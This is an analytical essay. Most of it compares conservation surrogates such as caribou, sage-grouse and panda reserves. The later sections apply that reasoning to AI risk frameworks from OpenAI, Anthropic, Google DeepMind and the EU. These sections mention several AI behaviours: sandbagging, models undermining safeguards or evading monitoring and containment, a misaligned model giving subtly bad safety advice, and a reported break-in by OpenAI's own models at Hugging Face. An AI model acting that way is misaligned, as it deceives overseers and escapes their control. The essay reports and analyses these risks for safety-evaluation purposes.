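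These results contradict earlier evidence that land animals are poor surrogates for freshwater ones. They also fit the conditions that Tälle and colleagues identified. The map squares were about 50 kilometres across, which favours agreement. Dragonflies were the easiest target (0.80 under the first strategy), and many threatened dragonflies depend on forests, as many threatened land vertebrates do. The four groups together scored 0.66, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 for each group alone. Even so, Sayer and colleagues warn that meeting the needs of land vertebrates won't be enough to conserve freshwater species locally, because the two face different threats, with dams and pollution mattering more in rivers.

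### Five measures of the same surrogates

Studies differ in species, region and method all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a good or bad result. Grantham, Pressey and colleagues separated these differences in *Effectiveness of Biodiversity Surrogates for Conservation Planning* (2010). They used two neighbouring regions of north-eastern New South Wales, Australia, that had similar wildlife, land use and mapping, and unusually good data on threatened species.

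Their surrogates were types of land rather than species. One map divided the regions into "environmental units" by rainfall, temperature, soil fertility and slope. The other divided them into "forest ecosystems", mainly by the kind of forest. A planner would choose sites to conserve 15% of the original extent of every type, and hope that this also covered threatened animals and plants. The researchers tested both maps in both regions against mammals, birds, reptiles, frogs, plants and all five groups together. They used five measures of effectiveness, which made 120 tests.

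Four of the measures depend on conservation targets for the threatened species. For most animals, the target was the area a viable population would need. The fifth measure compares two maps of each site's importance, one for conserving the land types and the other for conserving the species. The table gives the best score that any combination of surrogate and target group achieved.

| Measure of effectiveness | Best score, upper region | Best score, lower region | Maximum possible |
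|---|---|---|---|
| How much of its target the median species reached | 17% | 48% | 100% |
| Share of species that reached their full target | 11% | 28% | 100% |
| Surrogacy value, using the median species | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Surrogacy value, using the share of species at full target | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Correlation between the two maps of important sites | 0.47 | 0.46 | 1 |

The results can be used to argue for or against surrogates. The surrogates did significantly better than chance in 79 of the 120 tests, or about two-thirds, but even the best combination left 72% of species short of their targets. Grantham and colleagues judged effectiveness to be generally low.

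The lower region had a surrogacy value of 0.70 but a best score of only 28% for species at full target. Both are possible because surrogacy value compares the surrogate with what was possible on the same amount of land. If random sites met the targets of 14% of species, and the best possible sites met those of 34%, then meeting 28% would give a value of (28 − 14) / (34 − 14), or 0.70. The surrogate would have chosen sites well, but there would have been too little land to meet most species' targets. A planner can use the 0.70 to decide whether to use this surrogate and the 28% to judge whether the species are now safe.

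The choice of measure also changed which groups of species the surrogates appeared to represent best. Grantham and colleagues ranked the 24 combinations of region, surrogate and target group by each measure and compared the rankings. The first four measures agreed moderately, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.72. The map correlation did not agree significantly with any of them (rank correlations from −0.1 to 0.36). A surrogate could therefore identify the same important sites as the threatened species but cover those species poorly, or the reverse.

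Results also differed between the regions. Environmental units were the better surrogate in 24 of 30 comparisons in the upper region, and forest ecosystems were better in 20 of 30 in the lower one, although the differences were often small. Scores were mostly higher in the lower region, partly because conserving the environmental units there took 30% of the available land, compared with 11% in the upper region, and more land covers more species. Earlier researchers in the same part of Australia had found forest ecosystems far superior. They had tested a wider range of species and counted a species as covered if it occurred at even one chosen site.

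Grantham and colleagues used these results to criticize the meta-analysis by Rodrigues and Brooks, which used only one index and so could include only 27 of several hundred studies. Most of its tests of environmental surrogates also came from north-eastern New South Wales. The criticism is fair, although using one index makes the 27 studies comparable.

Land types can look much better under an easier test. *Effectiveness of Environmental Surrogates for the Selection of Conservation Area Networks* (Sarkar, Justus and colleagues, 2005) used climate, soil and terrain as surrogates for 719 species in Québec and 2,348 plant species in Queensland. The full set of surrogates did better than random choice on all four measures. With map squares more than about two kilometres wide, the chosen land usually met the targets for at least 90% of the species. But each target was only 10% representation,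 whereas Grantham and colleagues required enough land to support viable populations of threatened species. The choice of environmental surrogate also matters. Water shortage and nitrogen pollution did worse than random choice when Sayer and colleagues used them to choose places for threatened freshwater species.

### Caribou that overlap with most species and still miss most birds

Canada's boreal caribou show how a surrogate can pass one test and fail another. *Reconciling opposite conclusions in umbrella species evaluation* (Micheletti, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) seeks to explain why some researchers had judged the caribou a good umbrella species for forest birds while others, including Micheletti's team, had found that the umbrella "may leak".

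One common test is whether the umbrella species' range overlaps with the ranges of other species. The caribou passes easily, because its range overlaps with those of 90% of all boreal mammals and birds. But such overlap is almost inevitable for an animal that lives across most of the boreal forest.

Another test compares land managed for caribou with land open to roads and heavy logging. The caribou tends to pass this test too. Most forest species probably benefit when loggers stay away, so the comparison mainly tests whether conservation is better than no conservation.

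The third test starts from a fixed amount of land, as governments do when they promise to protect 30% of their territory by 2030. Micheletti's team compared the best caribou habitat in the Northwest Territories with an equal area chosen at random. The caribou habitat was better for fewer than 20% of the 71 bird species they studied. Caribou live almost everywhere in the forest, but their best habitat mostly differs from the birds'.

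All three tests describe the caribou correctly, but they measure different things. If Canada could protect most of the caribou's range, the overlap figure would be the relevant one, and Micheletti and colleagues accept that the species could then be an effective umbrella. If Canada can protect only a limited area, the comparison with random habitat is more informative. That comparison assumes that the alternative to a caribou reserve is randomly chosen land, which is rarely true, and Micheletti and colleagues acknowledge that a different comparison could change the result.

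## When protecting sage-grouse and giant pandas did not protect other animals

Micheletti and colleagues asked whether the best land for caribou is also good land for birds. After choosing the land, managers often mow, burn or fence it to benefit the surrogate species.

A surrogate that people only measure has to vary with its target. If owls are common where old hollow trees are common, counting owls is a fair way to find hollow trees, whatever the reason for the link. The condition is stricter for a surrogate that people manage, because whatever they do for it must also help the target. If managers raise owl numbers by putting up nest boxes, the forest gains no hollow trees, and the bats and beetles that live in hollow trees don't benefit. The owl count also becomes a worse guide to hollow trees, because it partly reflects the number of boxes.

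### Mowing sagebrush for grouse

The greater sage-grouse is a ground-nesting bird of western North America that conservationists often treat as an umbrella species. Adults depend on sagebrush, but chicks eat insects and soft-stemmed plants, and broods tend to use areas with fewer shrubs. Managers therefore thin the sagebrush in some places. In early 2014, a group interested in conserving the grouse mowed 149 patches of sagebrush in central Wyoming, 489 hectares in all, to a height of about 25 centimetres.

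Ecologists used the mowing as an experiment on three songbirds. Brewer's sparrows and sage thrashers breed almost exclusively in sagebrush and nest in the shrubs. Vesper sparrows nest on the ground and live in many kinds of open country. The ecologists counted birds and searched for nests at mowed sites and nearby unmowed sites for one season before the mowing and two seasons after, and they followed 812 nests. The mower had cut only about a third of the land at the mowed sites.

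The ecologists needed unmowed sites for comparison because songbird numbers change from year to year even without mowing. Suppose, using invented counts, that the average number of sage thrashers rose from 10 to 12 at unmowed sites and fell from 10 to 6.2 at mowed ones. Without mowing, the mowed sites would presumably also have reached 12, so the estimated loss is 48%, because 6.2 is 48% below 12. The ecologists' actual estimate for sage thrashers was also a 48% loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 68%.

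| Result | Brewer's sparrow | Sage thrasher | Vesper sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nests inside the mowed patches, before and after mowing | 22%, then 0% | 24%, then 0% | 31%, then 54% |
| Change in numbers at mowed sites, compared with unmowed sites | None detected | −48% | None detected |
| Change in numbers for each extra 10% of the surrounding land mowed | −7% | None detected | +5% |
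| Weight of nestlings for their size | No difference | No difference | About 9% heavier |

The clearest result is that the ecologists found no Brewer's sparrow or thrasher nests in the mowed patches in two seasons, and sagebrush can take decades to grow back. The evidence on the birds' numbers is less consistent, because thrashers declined in only one of the two comparisons and Brewer's sparrows only in the other. Both species kept nesting in the shrubs around the patches, and their nests survived about as well as before.

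Brewer's sparrows and sage thrashers lost about five square kilometres of nesting habitat to the mowing. But Wyoming also restricts oil and gas development across nearly 62,000 square kilometres to protect the grouse. That area includes 36% of the state's suitable habitat for Brewer's sparrows and 41% for sage thrashers, and both birds tend to do worse near drilling. Where records exist, managers thinned the shrubs on less than 3% of the protected land between 1994 and 2012. Protecting land for the grouse therefore probably helps these songbirds much more than mowing harms them.

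A different treatment for the grouse helped all three songbirds. According to Great Basin Fire Science Exchange's *Sagebrush songbirds benefit from conifer removal*, a team led by Elise Zarri found that the birds raised more young where managers had removed conifers spreading into the sagebrush. Working Lands for Wildlife, which supported that research, reports that removing juniper in Oregon increased the numbers of two sagebrush songbirds by 50 to 80%. It has an interest in good results, but the finding is plausible, since the grouse and the songbirds all lose habitat when trees replace shrubs, even though they prefer different shrub densities.

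No one could have detected this difference from overlap in range. The Sage Grouse Initiative's *Sagebrush Songbirds Under the Sage Grouse Umbrella* reports that three sagebrush songbirds are 13–19% more abundant near large grouse breeding grounds. This is a good reason to protect those places, but it doesn't help a manager choose between mowing shrubs and felling trees.

### Large carnivores in panda reserves

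China banned the trade in panda skins, cracked down on poachers and set up dozens of reserves, and in 2016 the panda moved from "endangered" to "vulnerable" on the international list of threatened species. *Retreat of Large Carnivores in the Giant Panda Distribution Range* (Zhang, 2020) describes how a team led by Sheng Li of Peking University checked whether large carnivores had benefited too. The team compared surveys from the 1950s to the 1970s with records from 2008 to 2018, collected at 7,830 camera sites in 73 protected areas. According to IFLScience, 66 of those areas were panda reserves.

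Dholes (Asian wild dogs) had disappeared from 95% of the protected areas where they once lived, leopards from 81%, wolves from 77% and snow leopards from 38%. Only one panda reserve, Wolong in Sichuan, still had all four.

The researchers' main explanation is that large carnivores need more space than pandas. A panda's home range covers 5 to 13 square kilometres, while a large carnivore's can exceed 100. An average panda reserve of about 400 square kilometres could fit at least 30 panda ranges side by side, but only about four carnivore ranges of that size. Real ranges overlap, so these are not population estimates. Most recent carnivore records came from two groups of adjoining reserves, covering 2,378 and 5,658 square kilometres, which fits this explanation.

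Space is probably not the only factor, though. Reserve staff and villagers recalled that leopards and dholes were still common until around 1990 and declined sharply in the middle and late 1990s. Zhang lists poaching, loss of prey, diseases from domestic animals and revenge for killed livestock among the possible causes, and a panda reserve may do little about several of these. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread range contraction of carnivores in protected areas of China*, also found no significant link between a protected area's size and the share of species it had lost. That doesn't rule out an effect of size, because a small reserve can adjoin others.

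The study by He and colleagues of 85 protected areas across China also provides a baseline for the panda figures. Nationally, dholes had disappeared from 91% of the protected areas where they once lived, close to the 95% in the panda's range. Protection for pandas seems to have made little difference to dholes, although the two studies probably share some reserves. Carnivores of all sizes had disappeared from an average of 59% of their former sites, and hoofed mammals from 37%.

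Both studies may count against the reserves some animals that died out before the reserves existed. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of their historical records come from old specimens. This possible error matters less for leopards and dholes in the panda's range if local people are right that both were still common after China's main panda programmes had begun.

*The effectiveness of using giant panda as a surrogate* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared wildlife records from 2001 and 2011 across more than 78% of panda habitat. Counts of large carnivores fell, but those of herbivores and medium-sized carnivores rose significantly. Forest cover and nature reserves both had positive effects on wildlife, which suggests that protection contributed to the gains. Herbivores may also have increased partly because they lost their predators, which He and colleagues describe happening in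 protected areas generally. Sheng Li, interviewed in *Leopards, wolves vanishing from panda conservation areas* (MacNamara, 2020), said that small carnivores, pheasants and songbirds had benefited and still called the panda an effective umbrella.

The most favourable figures for the panda as a protector of other species measure where those species live. In *China's endemic vertebrates sheltering under the protective umbrella of the giant panda*, Li and Pimm (2016) mapped forest mammals, birds and amphibians found only in China and marked the 5% of areas richest in these species. Over 96% of panda habitat overlapped with these areas, so almost any panda habitat is a good place to put a reserve. However, the panda's range leaves out many of the species. It includes 70% of the mammals and birds but only 31% of the amphibians, according to Scientific American's *Giant Panda Conservation Also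 Helps Other Unique Species in China*. Li and Pimm listed 116 species that still lacked adequate protection, 82 of them amphibians.

A species with needs similar to the giant panda's can still die out where giant pandas live. The red panda also eats bamboo in mountain forests, and *Sympatric Distribution of Giant Pandas and Red Pandas in Sichuan Province* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated that giant panda habitat covers 60% of red panda habitat in four mountain ranges. The study left out a fifth range, Minshan, one of the giant panda's main homes, because recent research indicates that red pandas have become extinct there. The 60% therefore describes only places where red pandas survive. In those places, red panda habitat extends higher up the mountains than giant panda habitat, and appears to lose more quality to nearby farmland.

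### Letting the most demanding species set the standard

The panda was a poor umbrella species for animals that need more space than it does. Lambeck (1997), in *Focal Species*, proposed using several species, each chosen for a particular need, to avoid this mistake. Planners group all the species at risk by what threatens them, such as habitat loss, isolation, weeds or fire. In each group, they find the species most sensitive to the threat and use its needs as the minimum standard. For example, they keep enough habitat for the species that needs the most and connect the patches so that the species least able to cross open ground can move between them. Lambeck concluded that a landscape managed this way "will encompass the requirements of all other species".

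The conclusion follows if each need is a minimum. If three birds need at least 20, 50 and 100 hectares of woodland, 100 hectares is enough for all of them. Lambeck's method would have based the size of the reserves on a leopard or dhole instead of the panda. The loss of other animals from panda reserves is therefore evidence against relying on the panda alone, but not against his method.

The sage-grouse experiment is a harder case for Lambeck because the birds have opposite needs. Vesper sparrows did better with fewer shrubs, and Brewer's sparrows did worse. Fire can create an even sharper conflict. If one plant needs a fire at least every 20 years and another needs at least 30 years between fires, no single schedule suits both, and neither plant is simply the more demanding. A manager can burn different areas on different schedules, but then has to know what lives in each.

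The method also depends on knowing the needs of every species at risk, since an unstudied beetle might be the most demanding, but planners have to choose from the species they can study. For example, in *An Assessment of the Focal-Species Approach for Conserving Birds in Variegated Landscapes*, Watson, Freudenberger and Paull (2001) applied the method to birds in 72 patches of Australian woodland and identified the hooded robin as the most demanding.

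In *An Empirical Assessment of the Focal Species Hypothesis*, Lindenmayer, Lane and colleagues (2014) tested the approach with long-term records of woodland birds. They selected focal species linked to threats such as isolation and the loss of important vegetation, then checked which other birds lived in the same places. Only some focal species were associated with many other species. One was an "antisurrogate", meaning that other birds were less likely to occur where it did.

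Lindenmayer and colleagues also found that combinations of focal species were not associated with substantially more bird species than single focal species were. This result is more damaging to the theory. One focal species shows only that a site meets one standard, and other birds may be missing because of a different threat. But a site with several focal species should meet several standards and so have noticeably more bird species.

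This was still a test of a measured surrogate. Nobody managed the woodland for a focal species and then checked what happened to the other species, so Lambeck's prediction about management could be right even though the birds' present distribution gives it little support. Species of conservation concern may also be the ones that focal species represent worst. Lindenmayer and colleagues warn that some of these birds may not live in species-rich places. Klamath Bird Observatory's *Select songbirds represent a broader suite of species and vegetation* suggests that declining species probably have different habitat needs from the focal species or face different threats.

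### Whether safeguards for the worst scenario cover lesser ones

The same argument is available to an AI developer: if the safeguards are strong enough for the worst threat scenario, they are strong enough for lesser ones. For this to hold for a particular lesser harm, four things would have to be true:

- The lesser harm depends on something that the safeguards control. Protection against model theft does nothing about a paying customer who misuses the model.
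- The worst scenario makes the greatest demand on every safeguard that the lesser harm requires. Being more severe is not enough.
- The safeguards operate wherever the lesser harm could occur, including in every product and for every group of users.
- Strengthening a safeguard against the worst scenario does not make the lesser harm easier or more damaging.

A more severe scenario does not always require stronger safeguards, as the invented scores below show. Each score, from 0 to 10, is how strong a safeguard a scenario requires. The developer has considered only the first two scenarios and sets each safeguard at the higher of its two scores for them.

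| Safeguard | Biological weapon | Major cyberattack | Mass fraud | Level the developer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against model theft | 9 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Detection of dangerous technical content | 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Detection of suspicious patterns across many accounts | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Fraud is the least severe of the three, and the first two safeguards are far stronger than it requires, but the third is too weak. A single conversation about a virus may be alarming in itself, whereas a fraud campaign may be thousands of messages that each look like ordinary business email. Following Lambeck's rule would have exposed this weakness, because the rule uses the highest requirement among all the species at risk, and the developer used the highest among only two scenarios.

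The owl boxes have a counterpart in AI safeguards. Before a developer adds safeguards, a model's virology score may partly indicate its general ability, and so how much it could help with other harms. If the developer then trains the model to refuse virology questions, the score falls, but the model may be just as useful to a fraudster as before.

The fourth condition fails when a setting that reduces one harm increases another. If a developer keeps records of conversations for longer, it has a better chance of noticing someone who plans a biological attack over several months, but anyone who breaks into those records will obtain more of other users' private conversations.

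## How OpenAI chose the risks it tests for

Planners using Lambeck's rule can consider only the species they have listed as at risk. An AI developer's safeguards also depend on a list. Since 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published three lists of the dangers it assesses and has explained most of the changes between them. The reasons it gave concern both how bad each harm would be and whether anyone could build a good test for it.

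### From four categories to three, and back to four

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) began with four "tracked" categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Model autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research. OpenAI planned to rate models in each category as low, medium, high or critical, and to release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place.

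OpenAI called these categories a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. This is more ambitious than testing for the four worst harms. If every catastrophe requires at least one of four capabilities, a developer who tests for all four will get some warning of any catastrophe, including those it never tests for directly. A plot to blackmail a government with stolen secrets, for example, would probably need hacking or persuasion. But the argument covers only catastrophes that OpenAI had envisioned, and the company described the list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns" and gave them their own row in a sample scorecard.

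OpenAI planned to act when the rating in any one category rose, because models may improve at different rates in different fields. It did not expect one category to predict another. It also grouped the risks partly for convenience, to keep the list fairly compact.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI also created a lower tier of "research categories", which it studies but does not commit to measuring before each release. Most of the other changes in April 2025 involved this tier:

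- OpenAI split model autonomy into three. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved the other two parts to the research tier. These were autonomous replication and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction.
- It moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research tier.
- It added two new research categories: sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a test than it would in real use, and undermining safeguards.
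- It removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI also removed the low and medium ratings because, it said, they had played no operational part in its work. It removed the category for unknown unknowns as well. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this category was meant to treat unknown threats as a danger without having to identify them first. OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically, but a review can add only risks that somebody has identified.

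OpenAI wrote the third list to meet legal requirements. In May 2026, its *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is included because it is one of four risks that the EU code requires every signatory to assess. It does not appear in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

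The legal list also has a much lower bar for severity, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two documents apply side by side, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

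Persuasion is thus back on a list of risks, now as "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI does not routinely test for it. OpenAI defines three tiers of increasing capability for each of the other risks but none for harmful manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory". In 2023 it had defined four levels of persuasion and sketched eight tests, including one of whether a model could write a phishing email that got employees to give away their login details.

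OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework again. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company had also just dealt with a break-in by its own models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) are mostly about monitoring and containing models during training, not about which other harms to test for. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework yet. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released GPT-6 Astra in September under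 the existing framework, as its first model at the critical level.

### Five criteria, four about the harm and one about the test

Version 2 was the first to give explicit criteria for tracking a capability. The risk the capability creates must meet all five criteria. Only the nuclear example in the last column below comes from OpenAI's own decisions.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Example of what it leaves out |
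|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm | A danger that nobody has thought of |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Help with nuclear weapons |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A scam that ruins a few hundred families |
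| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, with those people or at that cost using the tools of 2021 | Phishing emails no better or cheaper than those criminals already send |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | A gradual decline in the quality of news that readers and publishers can reverse |

Some of these criteria are stricter than others. "Net new" excludes little if OpenAI interprets it broadly, because a familiar harm can qualify by becoming much cheaper to cause. Propaganda, for example, could qualify because it now costs almost nothing to produce.

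The severity criterion excludes many harms. If each victim of a fraud loses $1,000, criminals would need 200 million victims to do $200 billion of damage. OpenAI does not say whether it would add up frauds by different criminals to reach that total. Such frauds presumably would not count together under the legal framework, because its $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident.

Developers broadly agree on three of the criteria. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, singles out risks with a large-scale impact, a credible pathway to extreme harm, and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible. These are all reasons to worry about a harm, but measurability is not, because being hard to test for doesn't make a harm any smaller.

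OpenAI has a practical reason for the criterion. Its framework requires certain safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and without a good test, nobody would know when to apply them. But the tracked categories are therefore the severe risks OpenAI believes it can measure, which may differ from the most severe risks. OpenAI may get excellent data on these categories and still know little about other risks, so the list is misleading if someone reads it as covering everything that matters.

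The research tier is a partial remedy, because OpenAI commits to developing tests for the categories in it and may later promote those categories. OpenAI has made some progress on loss of control. Its 2026 tiers for that risk describe a model that can evade monitoring or resist containment, although OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

### Biological tests for chemical weapons

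OpenAI does not measure everything even within a tracked category. Version 2 groups biological and chemical threats together but uses biological tests as the indicator for both. OpenAI explains in a footnote that biological threats are potentially more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a model's ability in biology indicates its ability in chemistry.

A developer that tested only for biological risk would miss a model that was below the danger level in biology but above it in chemistry. The opposite case matters less, because a high biology score leads OpenAI to add safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons.

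The method is therefore safe if models always become dangerous in biology first, but they might not. Making a known poison doesn't require keeping a virus alive and may be easier for a novice. If so, Goemans and colleagues' advice to test the easiest scenarios would mean testing chemistry. OpenAI could find out by running both kinds of test on a series of models and checking whether any crossed the chemical threshold first.

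The 2026 framework uses biological tests to stand in for a wider range of threats. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one risk, but OpenAI still gives priority to biological tests, and the framework's two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. A reader who sees "CBRN" on the list might reasonably assume OpenAI had measured all four.

Anthropic takes a similar shortcut with a better argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that can automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only whether models can automate AI research. It expects this field to suit the models' current strengths, so a model that can't yet automate AI research probably can't automate robotics research either. This argument still has to be checked, but it addresses the order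 in which capabilities appear, which an indicator depends on. Anthropic also cites convenience, saying that AI research is "more tractable to assess".

### Automated tests for danger thresholds

Before releasing any model that the framework covers, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability. It decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the model scores lower, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend no further action. The group can also order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI wants automated tests partly because it releases models more often than it used to.

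When a proxy task is a necessary part of an attack, failing it is stronger evidence that a model can't enable the attack than passing it is that the model can. A model that can't explain why a cell culture failed is unlikely to guide a novice all the way to a virus, but one that can explain it may still fail at the other stages. OpenAI likewise notes in its 2026 framework that success on such tests doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold.

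A low score shows that a model is below the danger level only if the testers brought out its full ability. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better prompts or give the model better tools. If the danger level is a score of 50 and the model scored 40 in testing, its real ability could be 45, which is still below that level, or 55, which is above it. OpenAI partly addresses this by also using other evidence and by treating some models as over a threshold when it can't rule that out, as it did with Astra.

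OpenAI's procedure still makes missed risks harder to discover than false alarms, because a high score leads to more scrutiny while a low score may end the investigation. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, which would be most informative if they included models with low scores.

### Cyber tests as a trigger for other safeguards

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out that cybersecurity is also the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's reasoning is that a model that can break out of its testing environment or get past monitoring could undermine the company's protection against every other risk. But a misaligned model might also do harm without hacking anything, for example by giving its developers subtly bad safety advice, and a cybersecurity score would be a poor warning of that.

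### Refusals in place of nuclear tests

OpenAI gives two reasons for no longer tracking nuclear risk. One is that a model can't supply the nuclear material, a physical barrier that CSIS also describes. The other is that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside classified work.

The physical barriers suggest that the risk is small, while classification means only that OpenAI can't measure it well. If the barriers are as strong as OpenAI believes, leaving nuclear weapons out of the tracked list is sensible whether or not anyone can build a test. If they are weaker, perhaps for a government that already has some of the material, the risk may be larger than OpenAI thinks, and it has no test that would show this.

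Instead of testing capability, OpenAI checks how well its models refuse requests for help with building weapons. This measures the models' propensity to help and shows whether the ordinary safeguards work, but not how much a model could help someone who bypassed them or stole the model. For biological weapons, however, OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, to find out how much help an attacker could get.

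### What other developers and the EU list

Other developers have faced the same choices. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) uses "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 the company added an earlier set of "tracked capability levels" in some fields. The table compares this framework with the current lists of OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU.

| Risk | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI, legal framework (May 2026) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | EU code (July 2025) |
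|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tiers | Two thresholds | Critical level | Must assess |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, no specific tiers | No threshold | Critical level for CBRN as a whole | Must assess |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tiers | No threshold | Critical level | Must assess |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Critical levels | Part of loss of control |
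| Misalignment or loss of control | Research only | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Threshold | Critical levels | Must assess |
| Manipulation | Not included | Listed, no tiers | No threshold | Critical level | Must assess |

A company may test for a risk without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in this policy, but it evaluates its models' cyber abilities and has built safeguards against their misuse. The EU's four risks are a minimum, since the code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

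Developers' lists of risks overlap heavily. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. But developers did not choose these risks independently, so the overlap is weaker evidence that they found the right ones, and all five lists could omit the same risk. OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's earlier framework, several companies work together through the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI's 2026 list closely follows the laws it responds to.

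The disagreements are therefore informative, and the clearest is over manipulation. Google DeepMind set a critical level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. So at least one leading developer thought it could define a dangerous level of manipulation, although a good test requires more than a definition.

### The dispute over persuasion

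OpenAI said it dropped persuasion in 2025 because such risks don't meet its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of them need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for labels and laws that help people trace where content came from. OpenAI still studies how persuasive its models are, but their release no longer depends on the results.

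The general defence of this decision is that the most severe risks should get the most attention. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many lesser harms and that a high bar keeps the most severe risks from being crowded out. Google DeepMind also aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, and Anthropic leaves lesser concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI's safety summary for Astra offers some evidence that lesser harms do get attention. In it, OpenAI reports that the model behaves better than the previous one when users ask for help with fraud or planning violence.

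Persuasion is also hard to test before release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote several critics of the change. They also quote an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who found it reasonable because of this difficulty and thought persuasion more amorphous than weapons or hacking. The effect of a message depends on who hears it, from whom and how often, so a trial on paid volunteers may be a poor guide to its effect in an election campaign. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

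The critics objected for different reasons. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that helps people detect manipulated media, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, argued that OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might lower the priority of risks just as their models came close to posing them.

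Bogen's worry had some basis. OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the 2023 framework, a high rating would have delayed a release until safeguards lowered the rating, and the framework used this case as its first worked example. But a medium rating meant only that a model could write text roughly as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI expected a high rating soon.

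The severity argument is weaker for persuasion than for most of the other risks the framework leaves out. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and dollars, and a stolen election may involve none of these directly. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that a model rated high for persuasion could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes" and that one rated critical would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. In version 2, it did not explain why it no longer considered such outcomes severe enough.

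Handing the problem to other teams also changes how OpenAI can respond when a model becomes more dangerous. OpenAI can stop a release because of a risk in a tracked category, but a usage policy takes effect only after the release, and the company can't monitor people who download a model and run it on their own computers. For models that OpenAI hosts, though, watching real influence operations may well reveal more than any laboratory test could.

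OpenAI could have kept measuring whether each model was more persuasive than the last, without letting a doubtful test block a release. In May 2026, thirteen months after removing the persuasion category, it told regulators it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation.

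## How much of the listed range of AI risk public tests cover

OpenAI tracks three kinds of risk. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried to list every kind that anyone has named, in a database called the AI Risk Repository. They compiled it from other people's lists, which they found by searching academic databases, following citations and asking experts for suggestions (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The latest, from December 2025, has 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

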